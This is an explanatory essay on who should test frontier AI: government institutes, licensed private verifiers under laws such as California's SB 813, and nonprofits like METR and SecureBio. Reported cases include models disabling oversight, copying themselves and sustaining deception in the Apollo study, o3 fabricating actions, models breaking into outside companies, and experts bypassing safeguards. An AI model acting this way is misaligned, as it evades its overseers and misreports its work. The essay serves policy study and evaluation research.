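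Assessing maturity means choosing a field that matters to policy and finding out what AI can already do in it. A government might ask whether diagnostic systems are ready for Britain's National Health Service, or how well software can recognise the same pedestrian on different cameras. Where no good test exists, the government should pay for one. Robotics is hard to test because experiments are expensive and laboratories differ. Amazon ran an annual robotics contest in picking and stowing goods from 2015 to 2017. Whittlestone and Clark believe the company ended it because progress was disappointing. A government might have had reason to continue, because knowing that progress is slow also helps anyone planning for automation.

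Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government would set up a measurement body whose work never reached the people making decisions. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, each answering a question that some department already had. Their suggestions included:

- checking which groups of people AI datasets leave out, and paying for new data to fill the gaps;
- using publication records to compare countries' strengths in AI research;
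- holding competitions to find flaws in widely used vision systems or to test industrial robots;
- tracking which jobs and industries use AI, and how much they spend on it;
- recording cases of harm nationally;
- tracking who controls the talent, data and computing power that AI development needs.

Whittlestone and Clark would have governments pay universities and companies to do tasks that need deeper technical expertise, such as reading new papers for breakthroughs or building a test that does not yet exist. Governments would still set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, indexes and search tools), so that they could reuse it for new questions and depend less on contractors. They would also gain staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments. Under the EU's planned AI law, Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to help decide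 what checks on products should involve, so that companies could not write the rules for themselves. They did not expect governments to check most products.

Under their proposal, governments would examine only commercially available systems and would see no more of a company's information than an ordinary customer. That is enough to test a facial recognition product but not to learn about a model that a developer is still training or using only internally. More recent proposals go further. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the US government's AI centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own.

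### Why public evaluators might do better

A private evaluator can do little if a developer refuses or limits access. SecureBio, for example, had to settle for four days with an OpenAI model. A government can make access a legal duty. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require anyone who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to submit it to the Department of Energy for testing. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, could not release the model without complying, and would face steep daily fines for violations. The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), gives a purpose close to Whittlestone and Clark's: to base regulation on "empirical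 testing".

Mandatory testing could also stop developers from racing to release their systems. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, blames the weakness of voluntary safeguards on "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In the earlier example of two rival developers, a rule that made both wait for test results would let each gain $5 million without losing customers to the other. But a law could instead require developers to give private evaluators access, so this argument supports mandatory testing more than it supports a government laboratory.

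The case for public staff is stronger where a test depends on secrets. Intelligence agencies, for example, hold some of the best evidence for building a realistic threat model of a chemical attack. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Outside testers could obtain clearances, as defence contractors do. A more serious drawback is that governments usually cannot publish a classified test, so even if it protects the public, other evaluators cannot reuse it and customers cannot learn from it.

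Taxes also solve the free-rider problem, because a government could pay for the $12 million test suite in the earlier example, and keep updating it, without first persuading a thousand businesses to contribute. Whittlestone and Clark add that projects at think tanks or companies may be short-lived, while a body with a legal mandate is more likely to last. Universities would find it hard to fill this role. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that relying on companies for access may influence which questions academics choose to study.

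A public evaluator's staff also don't depend on the developer's repeat business for their pay. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. But a government institute loses most of this independence if it tests models under voluntary agreements, because it also wants the company to let it back in.

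Finally, voters can remove a government that does the job badly. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". In a survey that spring, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. However, a government can require tests without running them, and voters can hold officials responsible only for what they can see. In August, members of Congress had to ask why the US centre had stopped publishing its test reports.

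### The public bodies in late 2026

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body for measuring AI, and an international network links such bodies. Their powers and resources differ greatly.

| Body | Main task | Money and staff | Legal powers | A result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and researches their risks | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None over developers; access is voluntary | Found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025 |
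| US centre (CAISSI) | Tests models and develops voluntary standards | $10 million a year; a very small staff | None over developers; access is voluntary | DualChem, the chemistry test built with Scale AI |
| EU AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose models | Part of the European Commission; more than 125 staff in 2025, not all working on safety | Can demand information, test models and seek fines | Organised the drafting of the EU code of practice |
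| International network | Shares test methods among its ten members | Relies on members' staff | None | Guidance for third-party evaluators, July 2026 |

The UK institute, which opened in 2023, comes closest to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. It has technical staff inside a government department, and its free evaluation software, Inspect, is itself a public good. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared safeguards across generations of models. The institute's experts could still get past all of them, but in one comparison the time they needed had risen from minutes to hours. A developer testing only its own products could not have made such a comparison across companies. However, the institute cannot require developers to give it access, and most of the developers it depends on are American.

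The US centre is much weaker than the government's interest in AI would suggest. Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would fill in, and he was still doing both jobs in November. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that by then the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

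Congress has never formally authorised the centre. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An earlier draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year, ten times the centre's current budget, for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. For now the centre works under a presidential order, also from June, that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

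Only the EU AI Office has compulsory powers. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model directly, appoint independent experts to help, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to offer much evidence of how compulsory public testing works in practice. The office also intends to use contractors, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help in assessing risks such as chemical weapons and loss of control.

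The international network is useful mainly because governments working separately duplicate one another's work and get results they cannot compare. Its members have jointly tested models in several languages, which few private customers would pay for. The network has no authority over developers or even its own members.

### Proposed powers for government evaluators

Two American proposals from the end of 2026 give government evaluators very different jobs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place them inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that these evaluators would test models before a company released them or even used them internally. Internal use matters because a developer may use its most capable model to write code or do research for months before any customer sees it.

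Under the draft, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The US centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean it could ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such limits, evaluators would have to follow a developer's progress continuously, not just test one finished model.

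Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, gives the basic argument in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself". The outline's weakness is its timetable. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, and developers release new models every few months.

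Public officials would do less of the testing under the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December. He had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require AI companies to admit "truly independent monitors". His bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but independent verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Government staff would mainly judge other people's evidence. The government would still need staff with enough expertise to recognise a poor test, but probably fewer people and less computing power than if it tested every model itself.

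Gottheimer's own bill, the American AI Security Act, shows why staffing matters in any such scheme. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed reviewer would let models through by default.

None of these proposals is law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of those rules uncertain under divided government. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments.

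Finland's foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries could join California and use their combined economic weight to persuade the largest companies to follow the statement's safety guidelines. This might work because developers want access to those markets. But support for independent evaluation does not commit a country to building its own laboratory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology also doubts that an international framework can make much progress before the United States has a domestic one.

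### Governments' own conflicts of interest

A government may not be a neutral judge of AI companies. It buys their products, wants them to create jobs, and may want their models for its military and intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency, for example, defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that excels at finding software flaws is both a danger to it and a useful tool. A state that builds its own models, or backs a national company, also competes with other developers it tests.

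The renaming of the UK institute illustrates several of these conflicts. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Biased facial recognition had been Whittlestone and Clark's main example of something governments should monitor. In the same announcement, the government presented an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services, so the department that oversees the institute was looking to one of the companies the institute evaluates as a possible supplier.

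In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government has since renamed it again, as CAISSI. The international network also removed "Safety" from its name in December 2025.

The centre's reports are better evidence of the problem than its new name, which does not prove that its findings have changed. In September 2025 it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than American ones, and Lutnick presented the results as a victory for American AI. The measurements may well have been right, but readers could not tell whether the centre would have published an equally damaging report on an American company, and it later stopped publishing such reports.

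Hatheway raises a related objection to the White House's plans for vetting models. She argues that the review is neither independent nor meaningful oversight if companies help design it and a bad result has no consequences. In her view, replacing the judgement of a few chief executives with that of intelligence officials influenced by industry would be no improvement.

Defenders of public evaluation reply that the British case weakens their argument less than it seems to, because the institute kept testing models after its name changed, remained far larger than the private evaluators, and kept publishing unwelcome findings about companies' safeguards. They also argue that voters are entitled to elect ministers who care more about cyberattacks than about bias. Political control is a problem for measurement when ministers can suppress or alter results, but much less so when they openly choose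 which risks to study. Some people even welcome the US centre's closer ties to the White House, which they think could bring it more attention and money.

A second reply is that governments have dealt with such conflicts before. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the regulation to a separate commission. The promotional work eventually passed to the Department of Energy, where Hawley and Blumenthal would put AI testing. Car safety is a more encouraging example. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, even though the government also buys cars and wants the industry to prosper.

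For an AI institute, similar protection would mean a legal mandate, a director with a fixed term, a duty to publish results, and a place outside any department that promotes AI. The US centre has few of these protections, which helps explain how the executive branch could change its name twice and leave it without a permanent director. The EU AI Office's powers are harder to undo because they come from legislation, although the office must also promote European AI. Private evaluators add a safeguard if they can repeat the government's unclassified tests and publish different results. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI calls for continuous testing by both government and independent experts, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

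Putting the US centre into law would still leave it exposed to changes of government. An authorisation of $100 million a year allows Congress to spend that much but does not require it to, so a later majority could keep the centre's mandate but give it too little money to test anything.

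## The case for licensed private verifiers

A government that cannot count on funding for its own AI laboratory could require developers to pay private ones, while still deciding for itself how safe AI systems must be. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic outlined this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and a law journal published an updated version in 2026. Clark also co-wrote the 2021 case for government monitoring. The two proposals are more compatible than they seem, because a government that licenses private regulators still has to measure how well they regulate.

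### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark think current AI regulation has two weaknesses. Legislators can require AI systems to be fair or safe, but they struggle to turn this into technical requirements before the technology changes. They therefore leave the details to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to settle questions on which people disagree, such as how much unfairness to tolerate in a hiring system. A private body could write safety standards for riverboat boilers in the 1830s because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Under ISO's standard for managing AI, a business must set objectives such as fairness and document its work, but it decides for itself what fairness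 requires.

In a regulatory market, the government chooses the outcome and private regulators work out how to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons:

1. The government states the outcome it wants. This might be high confidence that even a skilled attacker could not get a frontier model to help terrorists produce certain toxins.
2. It sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed regulator.
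3. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences, and a public licensing agency made up of experts judges whether their methods would achieve the outcome.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed regulator, pays it and follows its requirements. The developer can switch to another later.
5. The government keeps checking the results, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails.

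The private regulators would write the detailed requirements as well as inspect their clients, and the government could authorise them to issue fines. A regulator of self-driving cars might demand data from the vehicles and use its own software to spot dangerous driving before it caused a crash. Its licence could depend on its clients' accident rate, or on a looser principle such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.

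Each private regulator would have to achieve the outcome set by the government to keep its licence. If this worked, a regulator could win clients only by finding a cheaper or quicker way to reach the same level of safety. Hadfield and Clark regard this incentive to invent better methods as the main reason for having a market. They argue that even if governments could hire top engineers, those engineers would lack the rewards and support that innovation needs. A market would attract investors, and people who now do safety work inside AI companies could leave and sell their expertise.

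The market could also spare companies from meeting different rules in every country. Suppose seven regulators check facial recognition for bias. Some audit the training data, others run statistical tests on the results, and one puts test cases before jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company can then look for one regulator licensed in every country where it wants to sell, while each country keeps its own goals.

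Supervision should also become easier, since a government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But this benefit applies more to banks and employers that use AI than to frontier developers. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September. If four regulators shared six clients, the government would have almost as many regulators to watch as developers, and a regulator that lost one client might lose half its income. Hadfield and Clark say that competition is hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, and they do not recommend their model for every setting.

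A government would also need to know which companies the duty covered. A register of frontier models could supply that information. Hadfield (2026) discusses such a register alongside regulatory markets in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*.

### Fathom's opt-in version

Fathom, an American nonprofit, has drafted model legislation based on a version of the idea. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom drew on the work of Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Fathom's licensed verifiers, called IVOs, look much like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators.

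Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from June 2026, describes a voluntary system, so companies need a reason to join. Fathom offers them a mark of trust that customers would recognise and "legal clarity", which in practice means some protection in court.

The contentious question is how much legal protection a certificate should give developers. An early version of the California bill that Fathom backed would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when someone was hurt. The victim would have had to rebut that presumption to win. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lax verifier's certificate nearly as valuable as a strict one's, unless the victim could show that the check was poor.

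The plans also differ in what a verifier can do when a client fails to meet its standards. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the verifier can fine the client and keep working with it. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that Fathom's plan has no equivalent, so an IVO's only serious sanction is to cut off its own revenue. Fathom looks to public officials to fill this gap. It welcomed a federal draft under which an IVO would report violations and imminent threats to attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene or impose penalties.

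Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and keep the opt-in system for other harm to people and property. It says that a competitive market fits the opt-in system "more naturally" than the compulsory one. This is a significant concession, because the compulsory system would cover the risks that worry legislators most.

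### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues also want private organisations, both commercial and nonprofit, to do the checking. They do not trust companies to check themselves, and they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and speed. They say more than Hadfield and Clark about who would supervise the auditors. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke accreditation. The government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards, which would give those standards public authority. They hope that the nonprofit, as a private body, could still change its methods as quickly as the industry changes.

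Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms, so that a firm with a good record in network security would not automatically qualify to assess biological risks. They ask companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of existing auditors. These assessments could begin without a new law.

Buyers need this sort of help because they face the same lemons problem with evaluators as with used cars. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".

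Several of Brundage and colleagues' rules aim to stop developers from shopping for an easy auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms, and choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the developer selected. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors.

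Their plan depends less than Hadfield and Clark's on a public definition of "safe enough". The auditors would compare a company's conduct with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where regulations are sparse, even an excellent audit might show only that a company matches its best competitors, and all of them could be taking too much risk.

### What California has enacted

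California has a law for designating IVOs, but legislators removed much of the original plan before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the changes to State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill. Under the original version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three-year terms, and their certificates would have carried the presumption of reasonable care.

By July 2026 the bill instead created a seven-member state commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have published a minimum standard for complying with state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September omitted the presumption, the commission and both standards.

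The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the work to California's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide how an organisation applies to become an IVO, what qualifies it, and when to suspend or remove it. The agency has to consider at least four things about each applicant:

- whether it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable measures and methods;
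- whether its staff have enough technical expertise;
- whether it manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- whether it is free from the assessed company's control.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. The agency's procedures for removing an IVO must cover misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other failings.

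Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to include what the IVO found about any AI system, so it will help the state supervise verifiers, but the public may learn little about models from it. An IVO can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it justifies the redactions and keeps the originals for five years.

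No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker than the original presumption and probably gives developers less reason to volunteer. But it also lets the victim's lawyer argue that the audit was superficial. The law specifies how the agency should judge verifiers, but it omits the first step of a regulatory market, which is to set the level of safety that a model must reach.

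A companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a wider group of auditors. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, from 1 January 2029 anyone who wants to sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California must first register with the same agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

Registered auditors must keep their reports for ten years and state in each one what they examined, what they found, how the company should fix any deficiencies, and what the audit could not establish. They may not audit a company if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. The agency can investigate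 violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

The Assembly committee noted in July that California had not yet enacted a law requiring independent AI audits, and neither of these laws added such a requirement. So for now, AB 1405 will mostly govern audits that companies choose to buy.

### What California may do next

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. It moved the deadline for the IVO criteria and procedures eight months earlier, to 1 May 2027. The registry must also open in 2027, though Mondaq's briefing gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date. The order asked the agency to consult experts on stronger measures, such as placing IVO staff inside frontier developers and having IVOs verify the safety frameworks those developers must publish under SB 53, a 2025 law.

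The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to companies. A surcharge on the fees companies pay their auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service.

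| Question | Law in December 2026 | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers undergo independent assessment? | No | Yes, at every stage from training to deployment |
| Does the state set safety standards for models? | Not under SB 813 or AB 1405 | Yes, a baseline for all AI companies |
| Do verifiers need state approval? | IVO status is optional; auditors must register from 2029 to do covered audits | Yes, a licence that the state can revoke |
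| Who chooses the verifier? | The company | Possibly the state |
| Who pays? | The company, at market rates that do not depend on the result | The company, with a surcharge for CalCompute |

The recommendations would bring California much closer to Hadfield and Clark's model, but the state would assign each developer a regulator instead of letting it choose one. They cover only catastrophic risks, although the report's coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to make them law. Becerra has promised to act quickly on other parts of the report, namely incident reporting and shutdown powers, and he supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

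### The federal bill and other states

Members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as the successor to the discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the bill would require the largest frontier developers nationwide to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers. Developers would typically still choose and pay their own IVO.

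Trahan has since revised the bill. As Hashim and colleagues described it in December, it would let the government block dangerous models and would not override stronger state laws, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The lack of standards may be its biggest weakness as a regulatory market. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, wrote of the July version that IVOs would judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds". Without a binding standard, the developer, the IVO or the official who can block the model must decide what is acceptable. If each IVO decides for itself, the IVOs can compete by offering a lower standard.

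Connecticut's pilot is closer to Fathom's opt-in plan. The state sets the safety outcomes, and a certificate from an approved IVO helps a company in court without shielding it completely. Virginia has so far only directed a state commission to study the idea.

### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Scholl thinks a market in verification will reward the wrong qualities. A licence obliges every verifier to apply the government's minimum rules, but applying stricter ones makes a verifier slower and more expensive than its rivals. A developer that dislikes a verdict can switch to another verifier, as banks did with government-certified credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash.

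In many industries customers object to lax checks. A building's buyer, for example, wants a strict fire inspection because they do not want it to burn down. Scholl doubts that AI customers would be as demanding, since some of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Some customers might even see minimal oversight as a sign that a developer was focusing on the features they wanted.

A calculation with invented figures helps to show when a licence would keep a verifier honest. Suppose that a strict report would lose the verifier a client worth $2 million in profit, and that its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. Leniency pays if

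B > p × L

where B is the profit from keeping the client, L is the value of the licence, and p is the probability that the government detects the leniency and withdraws the licence. With these figures, leniency pays whenever p is below 10%. If the government caught one lenient report in twenty, the expected loss would be $1 million and the verifier would gain by going easy on the client. If it caught one in five, the expected loss would be $4 million and a strict report would be the better choice. This leaves out conscience and reputation, which restrain many evaluators, but a licensing system also has to work for those they do not restrain.

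For some risks, the government could easily detect a lenient verifier. If the self-driving cars overseen by one verifier crashed twice as often as everyone else's, officials would notice fairly soon. But catastrophes are so rare that careful and careless verifiers would have the same record in most years. To tell them apart, the government would have to repeat some of their tests or try to break through the models' safeguards itself. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will need technical experts for this kind of oversight, though they hope that rival verifiers will also expose one another's cheating. Licensing would therefore reduce how much testing a government had to do, but the government would still need people who could do it.

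Freedman and Hadfield defend licensed verification without mentioning Scholl. They are not neutral, since Andrew Freedman runs Fathom and Hadfield helped devise regulatory markets. They argue that the present system is worse, because developers decide what counts as passing and which failures to disclose. In July, for example, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. An outside verifier might have found the break-ins, but only by searching Anthropic's logs. A test of the finished model would probably have missed them. Scholl could also reply that a weak check may be worse than none if a certificate persuades customers and legislators to relax.

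Freedman and Hadfield also expect that a legal requirement would create a new profession and, eventually, a market in insurance against frontier AI risks. Insurance could partly answer Scholl, because insurers lose money when a certified system causes damage and so have reason to prefer strict verifiers. The Institute for Law and AI proposes making liability insurance mandatory, so that insurers would risk their own capital on each risk assessment. Neither arrangement would work as well for a disaster so large that the insurer could not pay.

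They say that the field does not lack technical talent, which is hard to reconcile with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred specialists worldwide. The shortage both supports and weakens Scholl's argument. Busy verifiers can afford to lose a client, so they have less reason to be lenient. But if only three or four organisations can do the work, the government will hesitate to close one of them. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for a similar reason.

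The most direct way to prevent leniency is for the state to assign verifiers, because a developer that cannot choose its verifier cannot pick a lenient one. Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random would also destroy the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. That loss may be smaller than he thinks, because the state could give more work to verifiers whose findings held up best when others repeated the tests. Verifiers would then compete for the state's approval instead of the developers'.

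An auditor of auditors would also help by raising p. It could inspect a verifier's files and repeat some tests soon after an audit, without waiting for an accident. Hadfield and Clark largely blame weak government oversight for the failures of the rating agencies and for those of aviation regulators before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If they are right, an auditor of auditors would need a budget that legislators could not easily cut.

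The safeguards California has already enacted do less. SB 813 stops a developer from making payment conditional on a favourable result, but a verifier that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please its client. AB 1405's 12-month rule addresses personal loyalties but not the verifier's financial dependence on its client. Making assessment compulsory, as the November report recommends, would stop developers from avoiding verifiers but not from choosing the most lenient one.

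Fines would not solve the problem either if a client could leave after paying the first one. Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, because this keeps prices down and encourages new methods, but regulators could then lose clients for being strict. A law could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to explain any switch to the licensing agency and forbidding a switch while a serious finding is unresolved.

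Licensing also leaves room for political interference. According to Scholl, Freedman has argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from political choices. Scholl replies that evidence that vaccines are safe has not protected them from politics. A licensing agency could overlook a lax verifier that worked for a favoured company, or threaten one whose findings embarrassed the government. Private verifiers would be harder to silence than a government institute if they had a right to publish their findings, but SB 813 does not give them that right.

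## The case for nonprofits, universities and civil society

Much of what outsiders know about AI products comes from nonprofits, universities and advocacy groups, which neither sell AI nor govern it. They can publish bad results, study questions no client would pay for, show their methods, and work with the people a system harms. California's new law gives its verifiers no right to publish their findings, but researchers who have no contract with a developer don't need the law to give them that right.

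### Freedom to publish and to choose the question

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested whether the model would refuse dangerous biology questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. It handled 99% of safe prompts correctly, so its weakness was limited to being too permissive with high-risk ones. A developer that had bought this test as a private audit could have kept the comparison to itself. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not poor results.

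Evaluators can give up this freedom by signing confidentiality agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR as saying that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, partly because such agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR needed no such agreement in 2025 to test two models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both tests as having no company involvement.

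The nonprofit METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, based on how long each task takes a person. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A single developer might pay to learn how its own model compares, but it has little reason to fund a public record of the whole industry, including its rivals.

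### What the nonprofit evaluators do

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR now concentrates on whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, and in 2026 it assessed that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that evaluators should repeat these company-wide assessments periodically, because testing one model at its release is less suited to finding this risk. METR wrote the report for donors, but the argument is sound, since a company may use a model internally long before releasing it.

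Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. In a 2024 study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, its researchers gave models a goal and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Several models tried to switch off oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. After taking actions like these, OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in over 85% of follow-up questions. The setups were artificial, and the study showed more about what the models could do than about how often they would do it in ordinary use.

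Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds public tools for understanding AI systems. Its researchers tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before release in 2025 and found that its responses often included made-up actions, such as running code on a laptop it did not have. Other researchers can use Transluce's software to search long records of agents' behaviour for similar faults.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works mainly on how audits should be done. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, launched it in January 2026 along with the four assurance levels he and his colleagues had proposed. It has since run a pilot with Google DeepMind in which the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This would let evaluators keep their tests secret even from the company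 hosting the model.

### Universities and common scales

Universities have contributed most to the tests themselves. Before Stanford researchers published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) in 2022, each developer reported results on the tests it preferred. On average, a prominent model had results for only 18% of the situations HELM treated as central. HELM tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96%. It also measured several qualities besides accuracy, including bias and how well a model's confidence matched its performance.

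This is the common scale that the economic argument for voluntary disclosure assumes. The Stanford group published its prompts and code, so a developer that disliked its score could repeat the test and say exactly what was wrong with it. This openness is an advantage over a commercial evaluator, whose methods may be its most valuable asset, but it also makes it easier for models to learn the answers.

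Academics also work out where measurements fail. NPR quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, as saying that each step from testing a model to testing a system to testing several agents together adds new sources of variation to the result. Buyers and regulators need to know why an evaluation is unreliable, but few customers would commission that research on their own evaluations.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

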